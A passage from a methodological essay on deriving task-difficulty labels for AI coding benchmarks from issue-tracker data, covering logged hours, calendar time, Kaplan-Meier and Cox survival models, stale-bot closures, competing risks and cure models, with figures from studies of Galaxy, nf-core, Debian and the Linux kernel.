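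Kwa and colleagues found that the models' results were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The strongest of the three models, o1, had a 50% time horizon of about 39 minutes. In a rough calculation with a steepness of 1 and base-2 logarithms, the time-horizon curve predicts an average success rate for o1 on the four issues of 89% from the maintainers' times and 24% from the contractors' times. Its average grade was 0.43, which is clearly closer to the prediction from the contractors' times, though not a tight match with either.

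Contractors and models struggled for different reasons, though. The contractors often didn't know the tools and had to find out, for example, what DVC (a program for tracking versions of data) was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. The agreement between contractor times and model results may therefore be partly a coincidence, and it may not hold for current models, which are far better at navigating a large codebase. In interpreting its time horizons, METR nevertheless describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little or no prior context could complete in two hours.

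This is a problem for tracker labels because maintainers or regular contributors often resolve the issues, so even a perfect record of their hours would give times like those in the maintainer column. Multiplying those times by ten wouldn't necessarily correct them. In the four cases above, the contractors needed between 64 and 93 extra minutes, a fairly narrow range, while the ratios differ by a factor of more than three. If most of the gap is the time it takes to learn how a project works, it will make up most of a newcomer's time on a five-minute fix and very little of it on a two-week one. Maintainers' hours would then understate the time a newcomer needs by far the largest factor on easy issues. Kwa and colleagues suspected the same kind of error in the SWE-bench Verified estimates.

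### Estimating the hours from the record

Few projects record how long people work on each bug, as Marks and colleagues point out, so researchers often use calendar time instead. *An Empirical Study on the Capability of LLMs in Decomposing Bug Reports* (2025) measured manual effort as the time from a report's creation to its resolution, which was as long as 2,309 days, and concluded that resolving bugs takes developers significant effort. The paper acknowledges that this interval doesn't show when anyone started work, which weakens the conclusion.

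Zhang and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of calendar time with activity. They studied bugs in three Eclipse projects, using logs that some developers had attached to their bug reports. The logs came from Mylyn, an add-on that records each time a programmer selects or edits code. The median time from assignment to resolution was 586 hours, or more than 24 days. The median time from the first edit to the last was 0.68 hours, or about 41 minutes.

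The second figure only approximates working time, because it leaves out any reading and thinking before the first edit and includes nights, weekends and other interruptions between edits. For one bug, the first and last edits were 14,790 hours apart, which is more than 20 months. Even if the typical developer spent a full working day on diagnosis before editing the code, the work would still be under 2% of the 586 hours.

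Testers can calculate the time from assignment to first patch for many trackers. This interval excludes the wait before anyone takes responsibility for an issue, but it still includes a lot of waiting. In the Eclipse data, the median delay between assignment and the first edit was 211 hours. Nearly 10% of the bugs had a negative delay because the developer started before the assignment, for example by reporting and fixing a bug before filling in the assignee field. Zhang and colleagues discarded these bugs. A benchmark builder who did the same might lose many quick fixes.

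The delay before the first edit reflects both how much attention a bug gets and how difficult it is. The median delay was 110 hours for severe bugs and 198 hours for less severe ones, which looks like an effect of attention. The delay was also longer for bugs whose fixes changed more lines and more files. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers spend more time preparing for large changes, but developers may also put such changes off. Either way, the delay should correlate somewhat with the size of the fix, even though developers probably aren't working on the bug for most of that time.

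Some trackers, such as Jira, let developers mark an issue as "In Progress". *Towards an Interpretable Analysis for Estimating the Resolution Time of Software Issues* (2025) uses this status to divide an issue's life into time before, during and after work, and treats the time during work as the developers' actual effort. *A Versatile Dataset of Agile Open Source Software Projects* (2022) provides almost the same interval in minutes for a large set of issues, but calls it only an approximation.

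The time an issue spends "In Progress" is a rough estimate of working time. Özkan and colleagues traced 906 top-priority ONAP bugs through the tracker and found that at least 38% never had that status, including 20% that went straight from open to closed. Some developers also update several statuses at once after finishing the work, which leaves an "In Progress" period of a few minutes or seconds. The interval can also overstate working time. *Measuring the Impact of Technical Debt on Development Effort in Software Projects* (2025) notes that it is a fair estimate only if a developer works on one issue at a time. A developer with four issues in progress for a week would appear to have done four weeks of work.

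Time recorded as work can also include waiting. In the 2025 analysis that splits an issue's life into three parts, the longest category of "during-work" time is more than five days, and its description includes issues held up by external dependencies. An issue that stays "In Progress" for a month while another project prepares a release may have taken only one afternoon of work.

*Not All Bugs Are the Same* (Catolino, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) used commit timestamps to measure how long fixes took in projects from Mozilla, Apache and Eclipse, counting from the first commit, or saved change, to the last. For most kinds of bug, this was between 2 and 30 hours. A fix with only one commit has a duration of zero under this method, even if the programmer spent ten days on it beforehand. The method therefore works worst for small fixes that are hard to find, and patch size is misleading for those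 fixes too.

Splitting the time can still change how difficult a bug appears. In the same data, developers began to fix database bugs soon after assignment, with a median delay of 4 hours, but then took much longer to fix them than most other kinds. These bugs would count as easy under a label based on the delay but hard under one based on the commits.

Commits and status changes can also be combined. *Code Red* (2022), a study of 39 companies' codebases, measures the time from when a developer moves an issue to "In Progress" until the last commit that mentions the issue. This measure includes work before the first commit and excludes the wait between the last commit and closure, so it should be better than either source alone. It still counts nights and time spent on other work, and it fails when programmers forget to mention the issue in their commits.

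The remaining option is to use projects whose developers log their own hours. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) analysed 171 commercial projects that followed a development method with detailed activity logs. It tested the common belief among software engineers that a flaw takes more effort to fix the longer it stays in the system, and found no consistent or substantial increase in effort for issues resolved in later phases.

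Menzies and colleagues counted delay in phases of development, such as design and testing, starting from the phase that introduced the flaw, rather than in days since someone filed a report. Their result is useful mainly as a reason to doubt that waiting *makes* an issue harder. It leaves open whether hard issues wait longer, which they would have to do for time in an issue tracker to work as a difficulty label.

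Logged hours are also becoming less reliable. METR (2026) reports that some developers in its productivity research struggled to say how long they had spent on a task when they used coding agents, because they often worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. Hours logged before developers began using agents are therefore safer for checking a tracker label, although language models are more likely to have seen the fixes for those older issues in their training data.

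## Estimating time to resolution when many issues are still open

Most open-source projects don't log the hours spent on an issue, so a tester usually has to use calendar time, which is incomplete for any issue still open.

The easiest approach is to leave out open issues, as Rees-Jones, Martin and Menzies (2017) did in *Better Predictors for Issue Lifetime* when they trained models to predict how long issues in ten projects would take to close. This makes resolution look faster than it is, because the slowest issues are the most likely to be missing. An earlier study by Kikas, Dumas and Pfahl, on which Rees-Jones and colleagues built, gave every open issue the same future closing date. This keeps the slow issues in, but the average depends on a date the researchers made up.

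### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

Suppose a project has ten issues. Six closed after 2, 5, 9, 20, 40 and 90 days, and four are still open at ages 10, 30, 100 and 200 days. The median time to resolution of the six closed issues is 14.5 days, halfway between 9 and 20.

A tester could also treat the ages of the four open issues as closing times, which gives a median of 25 days. This is too low, because all four will take longer than their current ages to close. Or the tester could assume that all four will stay open longer than any of the six closed issues did, which gives a median of 65 days. This is probably too high, since the 10-day-old issue may well close next week.

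The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses each open issue for exactly as long as somebody observed it. Whenever an issue closes, the method looks at the issues that were open and under observation just before, and works out what share of them stayed open. Multiplying these shares together gives the survival curve:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all closing times up to t

Here n is the number of issues under observation just before a closing time and d is the number that closed then.

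| Day | Under observation (n) | Closed (d) | Share that stayed open | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 44% |
| 90 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 29% |

Between day 9 and day 20, the number of issues under observation drops by two. One issue closed on day 9, and the 10-day-old issue left the sample because its outcome after day 10 is unknown. It still counted in the first three rows as evidence that most issues last longer than 9 days. Once it leaves, the six remaining issues share its weight equally, so each counts for 11.7% of the total instead of 10%, and the curve falls by 11.7 percentage points on day 20.

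The Kaplan-Meier median is the first day on which the curve is at or below 50%. Here that is day 40, nearly three times the median for the closed issues alone.

The curve stops at 29%, so we can't estimate the mean time to resolution from these data, because the mean depends on how long the slowest issues take. The median is also very uncertain with so few issues. Its standard approximate 95% interval starts at 9 days and has no upper limit.

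The method assumes that issues still open when last observed would close at the same rate as issues observed past that age. This is reasonable if observation ended only because the researchers collected their data then, and if the project hasn't changed much. In the Linux kernel, syzbot bugs took far longer to fix in the first two years than later, so a curve combining all years would apply the slow rates of old bugs to new ones. The method also needs a sample drawn from all issues filed in some period, because a sample of the issues open on one day contains too many slow ones.

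### The Cox model

A Kaplan-Meier curve describes one group of issues. To find out whether issues with error messages close faster, a researcher could draw one curve for issues that have them and another for the rest. But the two groups probably differ in other ways too. The Cox proportional hazards model estimates the associations of several features together:

hazard at age t = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

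The baseline hazard λ₀(t) is the closing rate, at age t, of an issue with none of the features. It can vary with age in any way. Each x is 1 if the issue has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't, and exp(β) is that feature's *hazard ratio*. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, among issues still open at any age, those with the feature close at twice the rate of those without it.

Suppose ten issues are open, five of them have an assignee (a person responsible for the issue), and one of the ten closes. If having an assignee doubles the hazard, the chance that the closed issue had one is 10/15, or 67%. If it makes no difference, the chance is 50%. To estimate β, a program makes this calculation at every closing and looks for the values that make the whole sequence most probable. The baseline hazard cancels out because it is the same for every issue being compared. Issues that are still open also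 contribute, since each one is in the comparison until its observation ends.

The share of issues with a feature that are still open equals the baseline share raised to the power of the hazard ratio. If the hazard ratio is 2 and half of the ordinary issues are open after 15 days, then 0.5², or 25%, of the issues with the feature are still open. A hazard ratio of 2 doesn't mean that these issues take half as long.

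The model's main assumption is that the hazard ratio is the same at every age. This can fail, as it did for bugs in Debian, a Linux distribution. In *Underproduction*, Champion and Hill (2021) drew Kaplan-Meier curves for Debian bugs of different severities. The curves were close together for the first few days, and about half of the bugs at each severity closed soon after they were reported. Later, bugs serious enough to block a release closed much faster than the rest. If the hazard ratio had been 2 from the start, only a quarter of the blocking bugs would have been open when half of the others were. So the ratio must have been near 1 at first and well above 1 afterwards. A single hazard ratio would average the two periods, and its value would depend on how long the researchers followed the bugs. Estimating one ratio for the first week and another for later ages would solve this.

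Features that people add after filing an issue cause a different problem. If an issue gets an assignee on day 60 but the model treats it as assigned from the start, the first 60 days count as time in which an assigned issue failed to close, and assignment looks less useful than it is. Assignment can also look more useful than it is, because developers sometimes fix an issue first and fill in the assignee field just before closing it. GitHub stores the time of each assignment, so an analysis can switch x from 0 to 1 on the day of assignment.

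### Difficulty and coordination in two scientific projects

Alam and colleagues applied both methods to 11,762 issues from Galaxy's active repositories, counting closure of any kind as the event. Of these issues, 4,008 (34%) were still open. The closed issues took a median of 15 days and a mean of 164 days to close. A quarter closed within two days, and the slowest tenth took more than 497 days.

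Galaxy's median of 15 days is misleading because it covers only closed issues. Every issue was at least five weeks old, so the share still open at any earlier age can be calculated directly. Half of the 7,754 closed issues had closed by day 15, which is 33% of all issues, and the other 67% were still open. Rough interpolation between the published percentiles suggests that the median for all issues is well over a month and may be around 100 days.

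In *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems*, Alam, Roy and colleagues (2026) also studied nf-core, a collection of standard programs for analysing biological data. Of the 15,760 issues in the study, 3,289 (21%) were still open. The closed issues took a median of 28 days and a mean of 131 days to resolve. Galaxy and nf-core each closed roughly 40% of all their issues within 28 days of opening, yet nf-core's median for closed issues is almost twice Galaxy's. Galaxy's median is shorter largely because more of its slow issues are still open and therefore excluded from the calculation.

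The Cox models for the two projects gave these hazard ratios:

| Feature of the issue | Galaxy | nf-core |
|---|---|---|
| Has a milestone | 1.65 | 1.11 |
| Has an assignee | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Has a "bug" label | 1.31 | 1.21 |
| Mentions an error | 1.21 | 1.18 |
| Contains a link | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| Has an "enhancement" label | 0.84 | 0.71 |

A milestone is a planned release or deadline to which maintainers attach issues. It mostly reflects coordination, because it means the project has decided to do the work and roughly when. The large difference between 1.65 in Galaxy and 1.11 in nf-core supports this reading, since two communities could easily use milestones differently, but it is hard to see why milestones would go with much easier issues in only one of them.

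Having an assignee is close to a direct measure of attention, and its hazard ratio is similar in both projects. It may also partly reflect difficulty, since people may volunteer for issues that look easy. Alam and colleagues treat assignees and milestones as retrospective associations, not as causes, because both can appear at any point in an issue's life.

The mention of an error is the feature most likely to reflect difficulty. An error message often shows where the program failed, and an agent that reads the issue gets the same clue. The association is modest, though. A ratio of 1.21 implies that at an age when 50% of issues without an error message are still open, 43% of otherwise similar issues with one are. Attention may also explain some of this difference, because maintainers may fix bugs before they consider feature requests.

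In nf-core, the largest hazard ratio that Alam and colleagues list is 1.43, for the label "good first issue". Maintainers generally give this label to issues they think a newcomer could handle, so it is a human estimate of difficulty already recorded in the tracker. But the label also attracts people looking for something to work on, so even this ratio reflects attention as well as difficulty.

Some features are associated with issue closure in ways that are hard to explain by difficulty. In Galaxy, issues filed by project members or owners closed more slowly (0.82) and had lower odds of being closed by the end of the study, while in nf-core, members' issues had higher odds. This may be because Galaxy's members use the tracker partly as a list of things to do someday.

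Analyzing only closed issues can be misleading. Among Galaxy's closed issues, those with comments took a median of 19 days to close and those without took 8, which makes discussion look like a sign of difficulty. But 75% of the issues with comments had closed, compared with 47% of those without. Probably nobody had looked at many of the uncommented issues, and the 8-day median excluded them because they were still open. After Alam and colleagues adjusted for other features, the number of comments had no association with closure.

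A hazard ratio measures a change in the closing rate, which is the attention an issue gets times the chance of success. You therefore can't tell from the fitted numbers alone whether a feature affects attention or the chance of success.

### Severity and the start of the clock

A bug's severity should affect how much attention it gets, and in Debian it does, because the project can't release its next stable version until it fixes the bugs blocking it.

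Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, found almost no such effect for security flaws in the Linux kernel. They followed 6,464 flaws listed in the public CVE catalogue through six long-term versions of the kernel. Many flaws affected several releases, which gave 32,857 cases. The median time to a fix was 1,976 days, or 5.4 years. It was 2,115 days for flaws rated critical and 1,562 days for those rated low. The rank correlation between severity and time was −0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

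This is weaker evidence against severity than it looks, because the clock started when a developer added the faulty code to the kernel, not when somebody reported the flaw. Presumably nobody knew about most of these flaws for much of those 5.4 years, and a high severity rating can't speed up the fix for an unknown flaw. The ratings also vary little, since outside databases give nearly all kernel flaws a similar profile. Although Przymus and colleagues used survival methods, they kept only cases with a known fixing date, which left out the unfixed flaws that those methods are designed to handle.

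They did find that newer kernel versions got fixes sooner. The median time to a fix was 1,112 days in version 6.12 and 2,677 in version 5.4. The rank association was 0.13, which means that ordering by version gets about 56% of comparable pairs right, compared with 50% by guessing. Much of this modest effect may come from the versions' release dates. Version 5.4 dates from 2019, so most of its flaws are in code at least that old, and a flaw from 2019 that gets fixed in 2024 has taken about five years. Version 6.12 came out in 2024 and can contain much younger flaws.

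A difficulty label should measure time to resolution from the report date at the earliest, because nobody was trying to solve the problem before then. If the tracker records when the project accepted the issue as valid, that date is a better starting point because it excludes the wait for triage.

### Pooling issues from different projects

A benchmark usually takes its issues from several repositories, and some repositories resolve issues more slowly than others. Fitting a separate model to each repository would account for these differences, but many repositories have too few issues. In Champion and Hill's Debian data, which cover 461,656 bugs in 21,902 packages, two thirds of the packages had ten bugs or fewer and 3,857 had only one.

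Their solution was to add a term for each package to the Cox model:

hazard of a bug in package j = λ₀(t) × exp(βx + q_j)

Here x is the bug's severity, and q_j is positive if bugs in package j are resolved faster than average. The model assumes that the values of q_j come from a common distribution, so packages with little data get estimates close to the Debian average. This is called partial pooling. As a simplified example, suppose the Debian average carries as much weight as five of a package's own bugs. If a package had only one bug, that bug would count for one sixth of the estimate and the Debian average for five sixths. If it had 100 bugs, they would count for 95%.

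Champion and Hill used q_j to look for neglected software. They ranked packages by speed and by number of installations, and called a package *underproduced* if it ranked clearly lower on speed than on installations. At least 4,327 packages met this definition. For many others, the range of plausible values was too wide to tell.

A tester could instead subtract q_j, so that issues from slow packages don't all look hard. Whether this is a good idea depends on why the packages are slow. There is some evidence that lack of attention is part of the reason. Underproduced packages more often received updates from people other than their official maintainers, which Debian treats as a warning sign. The model predicted 0.05 such updates for a package whose speed matched its popularity and 0.50 for one of the most underproduced. Champion and Hill point out that this isn't a fully independent check,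 because slow, popular packages may attract outside help anyway.

But difficulty probably matters too. Of the 30 most underproduced packages, 12 belonged to desktop windowing systems. The worst, GNOME Power Manager, has to work with everything from low-level kernel features to the user's screen, and Champion and Hill suggest that such packages may just be hard to maintain. Subtracting q_j would remove this difficulty from the label along with the neglect. This doesn't affect rankings within a repository, since every issue there loses the same amount. To compare issues across repositories, the tester should calculate the label both with and without q_j, and distrust the label of any issue whose rank changes a lot.

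Rees-Jones and colleagues argued that models for predicting issue lifetimes should use data from other projects by default, because this worked so well in their tests. Their models used features such as the length of the issue's text and how many commits and issues the project and the author had produced in the previous three months. The patterns that carry over between projects may therefore reflect activity rather than difficulty. They also dropped open issues, so the result applies only to issues that eventually closed.

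### Counting fixes instead of days

Measuring time in units of work is one way to allow for periods when developers are busy elsewhere. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) did this in *PROBE*, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find bugs without a report. They took snapshots of 20 repositories as of 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that were already present and that maintainers fixed in the following 18 months. To model when the fixes came, they advanced each repository's clock by one whenever its maintainers made a commit that fixed any bug. Across the repositories they modelled, the monthly number of these commits ranged from 175 to 378.

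The number of other bugs fixed while an issue waits can differ greatly between projects, even when the wait in days is the same. In those 18 months, sqlglot, a library for translating database queries, had 979 bug-fixing commits, and jsonschema, which checks the format of data, had 6. If a bug waited 90 days in each project, at the average pace sqlglot's maintainers would have made about 160 other fixes in the meantime, and jsonschema's would have made one. Being passed over 160 times seems to be much better evidence of difficulty than being passed over once.

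It is not 160 times better, however, because the busy project also had far more bugs to choose from (512 in the benchmark, compared with 6), so each fix was less likely to be for any particular bug. Counting fixes corrects for how much work a project does, but not for how it divides that work between issues. An obscure printer problem will still look hard if the project makes 160 fixes to popular features while it stays open. The unit may also change over time, since each commit will represent less human effort as coding agents make more of them.

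Paina and colleagues fitted three curves to the bug-fixing times: an exponential, which has a constant hazard; a Weibull, whose hazard can rise or fall steadily; and a lognormal, which has a much longer tail. They fitted each curve to the first half of each repository's commits and used it to predict how many bugs would be fixed in the second half. They then fitted the curves to the whole period and projected the totals further ahead.

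| Curve | Second half (actual: 1,049) | Fixed within 5 years | Ever fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 928 | 5,195 | 13,030 |
| Weibull | 957 | 5,326 | 15,089 |
| Lognormal | 1,008 | 5,884 | 747,859 |

All three predictions for the second half were within 12% of the actual number, and the five-year projections are similar. But the estimates of how many bugs would ever be fixed differ by a factor of more than 50, because eighteen months of data is too little to tell whether the curve soon levels off or keeps rising for centuries.

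An issue tracker lists unfixed issues, so a tester who uses one has more information than Paina and colleagues, who could see only fixed bugs. But the tracker data still can't show how many issues take longer to resolve than the age of the oldest ones. A label should therefore use medians or percentiles that fall within the observed range rather than an estimated mean, which also depends on times beyond that range.

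The benchmark also allowed a rough check of whether bugs that maintainers fixed later were harder for agents to find. Paina and colleagues compared the order of the fixes with the bugs each agent found, and detected no preference for bugs fixed earlier or later after correcting for the number of tests. Only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed a hint of favouring bugs fixed earlier. Agents found between about 130 and 510 of the bugs per run, so a strong relationship would probably have shown up. This is discouraging for a label based on time, but finding an unreported bug is a different task from fixing a reported one, and many of the late bugs may have waited only because nobody had noticed them.

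### From a fitted model to a label for one issue

A natural label for a closed issue is the share of comparable issues it outlasted. Suppose the survival curve of the ten issues above is the baseline for issues without an assignee. An unassigned issue that closed on day 40 outlasted about 56% of comparable issues, because the curve shows 44% still open on that day.

If the issue had an assignee from the start, its label should be higher, because it stayed open despite getting more attention. With Galaxy's hazard ratio of 1.35, the expected share of comparable assigned issues still open on day 40 is 0.44^1.35, or 33%, so the issue outlasted 67% of them.

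Adjusting for the error message in the same way would be a mistake, because it would raise the issue's label from 56% to 63% for having a message that probably made it *easier*. The model should include both kinds of feature so that it can estimate each ratio properly, but the label should be adjusted only for features that reflect attention. The tester has to decide which features those are. I would adjust for milestones but not error messages, and check whether adjusting for assignees changes the results.

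An open issue gets only a lower limit for its label. The issue that has been open for 200 days has outlasted at least 71% of issues, so its label is between 71% and 100%. The issue that has been open for 10 days gets a range from 30% to 100%, which is nearly useless.

A fitted model can also predict how quickly an issue will close from its features alone, but the predictions are poor. In nf-core, the model put 60% of comparable pairs of issues in the right order, when guessing would get 50%. It reached that figure with the help of assignees and milestones, which people may have added long after filing. The hazard ratios have narrow confidence intervals, such as 1.12 to 1.24 for error messages, but they describe an average over thousands of issues. Individual issues vary so much around that average that their closing times are still hard to predict.

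A closing time is also partly luck. If two issues are equally hard and get equal attention, so that both have the same constant hazard, there is an 18% chance that one will take at least ten times as long to close as the other. Among many identical issues, the middle 90% of closing times would run from about 0.05 to 3 times the average. A better model cannot remove this variation, because each issue closes only once.

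Averaging over many issues reduces the error. For a group of 50 issues that close independently, the typical error in the average time to resolution is about 14%, so a tester can compare groups of slow and fast issues with some confidence. For single issues, the data can probably support at most three or four broad bands. An open issue should get a band only if the lower limit on its time to resolution already puts it in the top band.

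## Telling fixed issues from abandoned ones

Alam and colleagues counted closure of any kind as the event in their Galaxy analysis, but a difficulty label requires the date of a fix. If a bot closes an issue because nobody has commented for two months, the closing date reflects the bot's settings, and the issue may have been hard, easy or not worth fixing.

### How unsolved issues end

| Ending | Usual trace in the tracker |
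|---|---|
| Won't fix | A "wontfix" label, or the closing reason "not planned" |
| Duplicate | A label, a closing reason, or a comment with another issue's number |
| Cannot reproduce | Often only a comment, such as "can't reproduce" |
| Inactivity | A "stale" label and a closure by a bot's account |
| Archived repository | None, because the issue stays open in a read-only project |
| Reporter gone | A maintainer's question with no reply |

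These traces are patchy, especially for older issues. People couldn't choose a reason for closing a GitHub issue until GitHub (2022) added the option, with "completed" as the default. GitHub (2024) later announced a preview that added "duplicate" as a reason. For earlier closures, a tester has to rely on comments and labels, and projects word their labels differently. For *Won't We Fix this Issue?*, Panichella, Canfora and Di Sorbo (2019) searched for a dozen variants of "wontfix", including "not-fixing" and "status: will not fix".

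A "wontfix" label doesn't always reflect a human decision. In *Should I Stale or Should I Close?*, Wessel, Steinmacher and colleagues examined how 765 projects had configured GitHub's older inactivity bot, which labels an inactive issue and closes it if it stays inactive for a further period. The bot's default label was "wontfix", and 270 of the 746 projects that used the bot on issues had that setting. In more than a third of these projects, the label may mean only that nobody commented for a while. GitHub's event log shows which account closed an issue, which is a better guide than the label to whether a person made the decision.

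Closures by people can be ambiguous too. According to GitHub's *Closing an issue*, anyone can close an issue they opened, and a reporter may do so because the fix works, they found a workaround or they lost interest. If the reporter stops responding, whether the issue gets closed depends on the project. In a discussion among Python developers, *Decision needed*, one participant argued for closing such issues if the tracker is mainly for maintainers, and for leaving them open if it is a record of anything that might be a problem. The same abandoned report could therefore be closed in one project and stay open for years in another.

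Open issues and pull requests stay open when a repository is archived. tjenkinson proposed in *use not_planned close reason* that GitHub's older inactivity bot mark the items it closes as "not planned". The proposal was still open when the bot's repository became read-only on 20 May 2023. A script that checks only whether an item is open would keep increasing the proposal's age, making it look harder each year.

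### What censoring assumes

The easiest way to handle an abandoned issue is to treat it as right-censored on the day it closed. The Kaplan-Meier method then assumes that people would have fixed the abandoned issues at the same rate as the issues that stayed open.

Suppose users file 100 issues on the same day. Each year, maintainers fix some of them, and at the end of the year a bot closes some of the rest as stale.

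| Year | Open at start | Fixed | Then closed as stale | Open at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Maintainers fixed 50 of the 100 issues. If a tester censors the stale issues, the estimated share fixed is 1 − (60/100 × 20/30), or 60%. Counting every closure as a fix gives 90%.

The second figure is ten percentage points higher because of the 30 issues that the bot closed in the first year. Maintainers fixed a third of the issues that were open in the second year, so censoring those 30 amounts to assuming that maintainers would have fixed a third of them too.

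This is doubtful because the bot closes only inactive issues. With its default settings, GitHub's current version (*Close Stale Issues and PRs*) labels issues as stale after 60 days without activity and closes them 7 days later. Any comment restarts the count. An issue that has gone 67 days without a comment is probably less likely to be fixed in the next year than one that people discussed last week. The assumption is even more doubtful for "won't fix" issues, because the maintainers have said they don't intend to fix them.

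The share fixed would be 50% if maintainers would have fixed none of the stale issues, 55% if they would have fixed the 30 stale issues at half the usual rate, and 90% if they would have fixed all 40 within the two years. The tracker data can't show which is closest to the truth.

Bots sometimes mark issues as stale when a fix is close. GitHub's *Make not_planned the default close-issue-reason*, a request to change the current bot's default closing reason, received a stale warning while a pull request for it was waiting. Somebody commented "bump", and the project adopted the change in September 2022. Without that comment, the issue could have looked abandoned even though a solution was finished.

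### Cumulative incidence

The *cumulative incidence* of fixes is the share of all issues that people have fixed by a given age. Issues that ended in another way stay in the total but can no longer become fixes:

cumulative incidence = sum of S × d/n over all fixing times up to t

Here S is the share of issues that have not ended in any way just before each fixing time, n is the number of issues open and under observation, and d is the number fixed. In the example, the first year contributes 100% × 40/100, or 40%, and the second contributes 30% × 10/30, or 10%. The total is 50%, the same as the simple count. The formula is needed when some issues are too recent to have been observed for two years.

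The same calculation gives 40% for stale closures. The remaining 10% of issues are open, so the shares of fixed, stale and open issues add up to 100%. Separate Kaplan-Meier estimates give 60% for fixes and, with fixed issues censored, 75% for stale closures, which add up to 135%.

Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, found a similar bias in medical data. Among patients hospitalized with heart failure, the estimated five-year risk of cardiovascular death was 43.0% when they censored deaths from other causes, but the cumulative incidence was 36.8%.

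Cumulative incidence is the right choice for predicting what will happen in a project. In the example, a benchmark builder should expect 500 of this year's 1,000 new issues to have a reference patch in two years, not 600.

The 60% figure is an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had closed an unfixed issue. Austin and colleagues question the relevance of such hypothetical figures in many practical applications, since patients can't avoid the other causes of death. Hypothetical figures are more useful for difficulty labels, because an agent can work on an issue whether or not a bot has closed it. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption about the abandoned issues.

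### Cause-specific hazards

When issues can end in several ways, statisticians call the hazard of a fix a *cause-specific hazard*. In the example, it was 40% in the first year and 33% in the second. A researcher calculates it by removing each stale issue from the denominator when it closes, as in censoring. But using it only to describe the issues that were still open requires no assumption about what would have happened to the stale ones had they stayed open. A standard Cox model can estimate how an issue's features affect this hazard.

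The cause-specific hazard is the right choice for comparing types of issue. Suppose a project has 100 bugs and 100 feature requests, and maintainers fix 40% of the open issues of each type every year. At the end of the first year, a bot closes half of the remaining feature requests but none of the bugs. After two years, maintainers have fixed 64 bugs and 52 feature requests, so the cumulative incidence makes feature requests look harder. The cause-specific hazard is correctly the same for both types, because maintainers fix open issues of each at the same rate.

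In practice, stale bots treat types of issue differently. Of 746 projects, 210 (28%) exempted bug reports, although Wessel and colleagues conclude that projects generally do so. The share was 68% among projects with separate settings for issues, but only 18% among those that used the same settings for issues and pull requests. GitHub's current bot can also exempt issues with an assignee or a milestone, so in some projects the issues that get less attention are more likely to be closed as stale.

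Another method, the Fine-Gray model, keeps abandoned issues in the denominator after they close. The second-year rate in the example would then be 10/60, or 17%. The model's hazard ratios describe how a feature affects the cumulative incidence. Austin and colleagues recommend it for predicting outcomes, and recommend cause-specific hazards for studying causes. In their data, heart-failure patients with cancer had a lower incidence of cardiac death (a Fine-Gray hazard ratio of 0.82), but among patients still alive, the rate was about the same with or without cancer (a cause-specific hazard ratio of 0.96). Presumably many of the cancer patients died of something else first. Statistical Horizons argues that the Fine-Gray model can be completely misleading on causal questions. Whether error messages make issues easier to fix is a causal question, so the cause-specific hazard is the better choice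 for a tester studying it.

### Issues that nobody will ever fix

A third kind of model assumes that nobody will ever fix a certain share of the issues. Statisticians call it a *cure model*, because in medicine the corresponding group is the patients whose disease will never return:

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S_u(t)

Here S(t) is the share of issues still unfixed at age t, π is the share that nobody will ever fix, and S_u(t) is the survival curve for the rest. If π is 30% and people fix half of the other issues within 100 days, 65% of all issues are unfixed on day 100.

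The model is appealing because some requests are impossible or unwanted. A Kaplan-Meier curve that levels off above zero suggests such a group exists. *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* explains that the plateau's height estimates π only if observation has lasted long enough.

It is easy to misjudge how many issues will never be fixed. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated 5,000 cases in which the event always happened eventually, but its rate periodically fell almost to zero. When observation ended after two to three units of time, a cure model estimated that about 55% of cases would never have the event. When it ended after six to seven, the estimate was 25%. Standard statistical tests supported both wrong estimates. An issue tracker could easily produce the same pattern if a project clears its old bugs only before major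 releases.

Putter and Andersen recommend modelling the competing outcomes instead. Part of their argument is specific to medicine, where everyone eventually dies of some cause, but the advice also suits issue trackers because they often record why an issue ended. A cure model is worth trying only if a project rarely closes unfixed issues and the researcher can observe issues for years after almost all the fixes have arrived. Even then, π would include both impossible and unwanted issues, so it wouldn't measure difficulty.

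### Why people abandon issues

Panichella and colleagues provide the best evidence on "won't fix" issues. They read 667 of them from 97 popular projects written mainly in C#, and recorded the reasons developers gave. In 54% of the issues, the requested feature was unnecessary or already existed. Another 21% reported problems that turned out not to be bugs, and most of the rest proposed changes the developers thought irrelevant.

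Only 63 issues (9.4%) described real bugs that the developers left unfixed, and they considered about half of those impossible or too expensive to fix. About 7% of all issues had a reason related to difficulty, counting also those that were difficult to fix or replicate and requests for features that would cost too much. This may be an underestimate, because it is easier to tell a user that a feature isn't needed than to admit that nobody knows how to build it. But difficulty would be the main explanation only if a large share of the other stated reasons were excuses.

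The time until an issue is closed as "won't fix" also seems to be a poor measure of difficulty. The median was 43 days and the mean 153. Unwanted or redundant feature requests had a median of 74 days and real bugs had a median of 52, although the difference could be due to chance. If a script counted these closures as fixes, many unneeded features would look harder than bugs that developers had decided would take too much work to fix.

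Difficulty probably matters more for bugs that people can't reproduce. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) covers 23,907 bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds automatically generated inputs to open-source programs. Of these, 22% had no verified fix and had been open for a median of 437 days.

| | Bugs | Unfixed | Share unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaky (not reliably reproducible) | 3,139 | 2,684 | 86% |
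| Not flaky | 20,768 | 2,464 | 12% |

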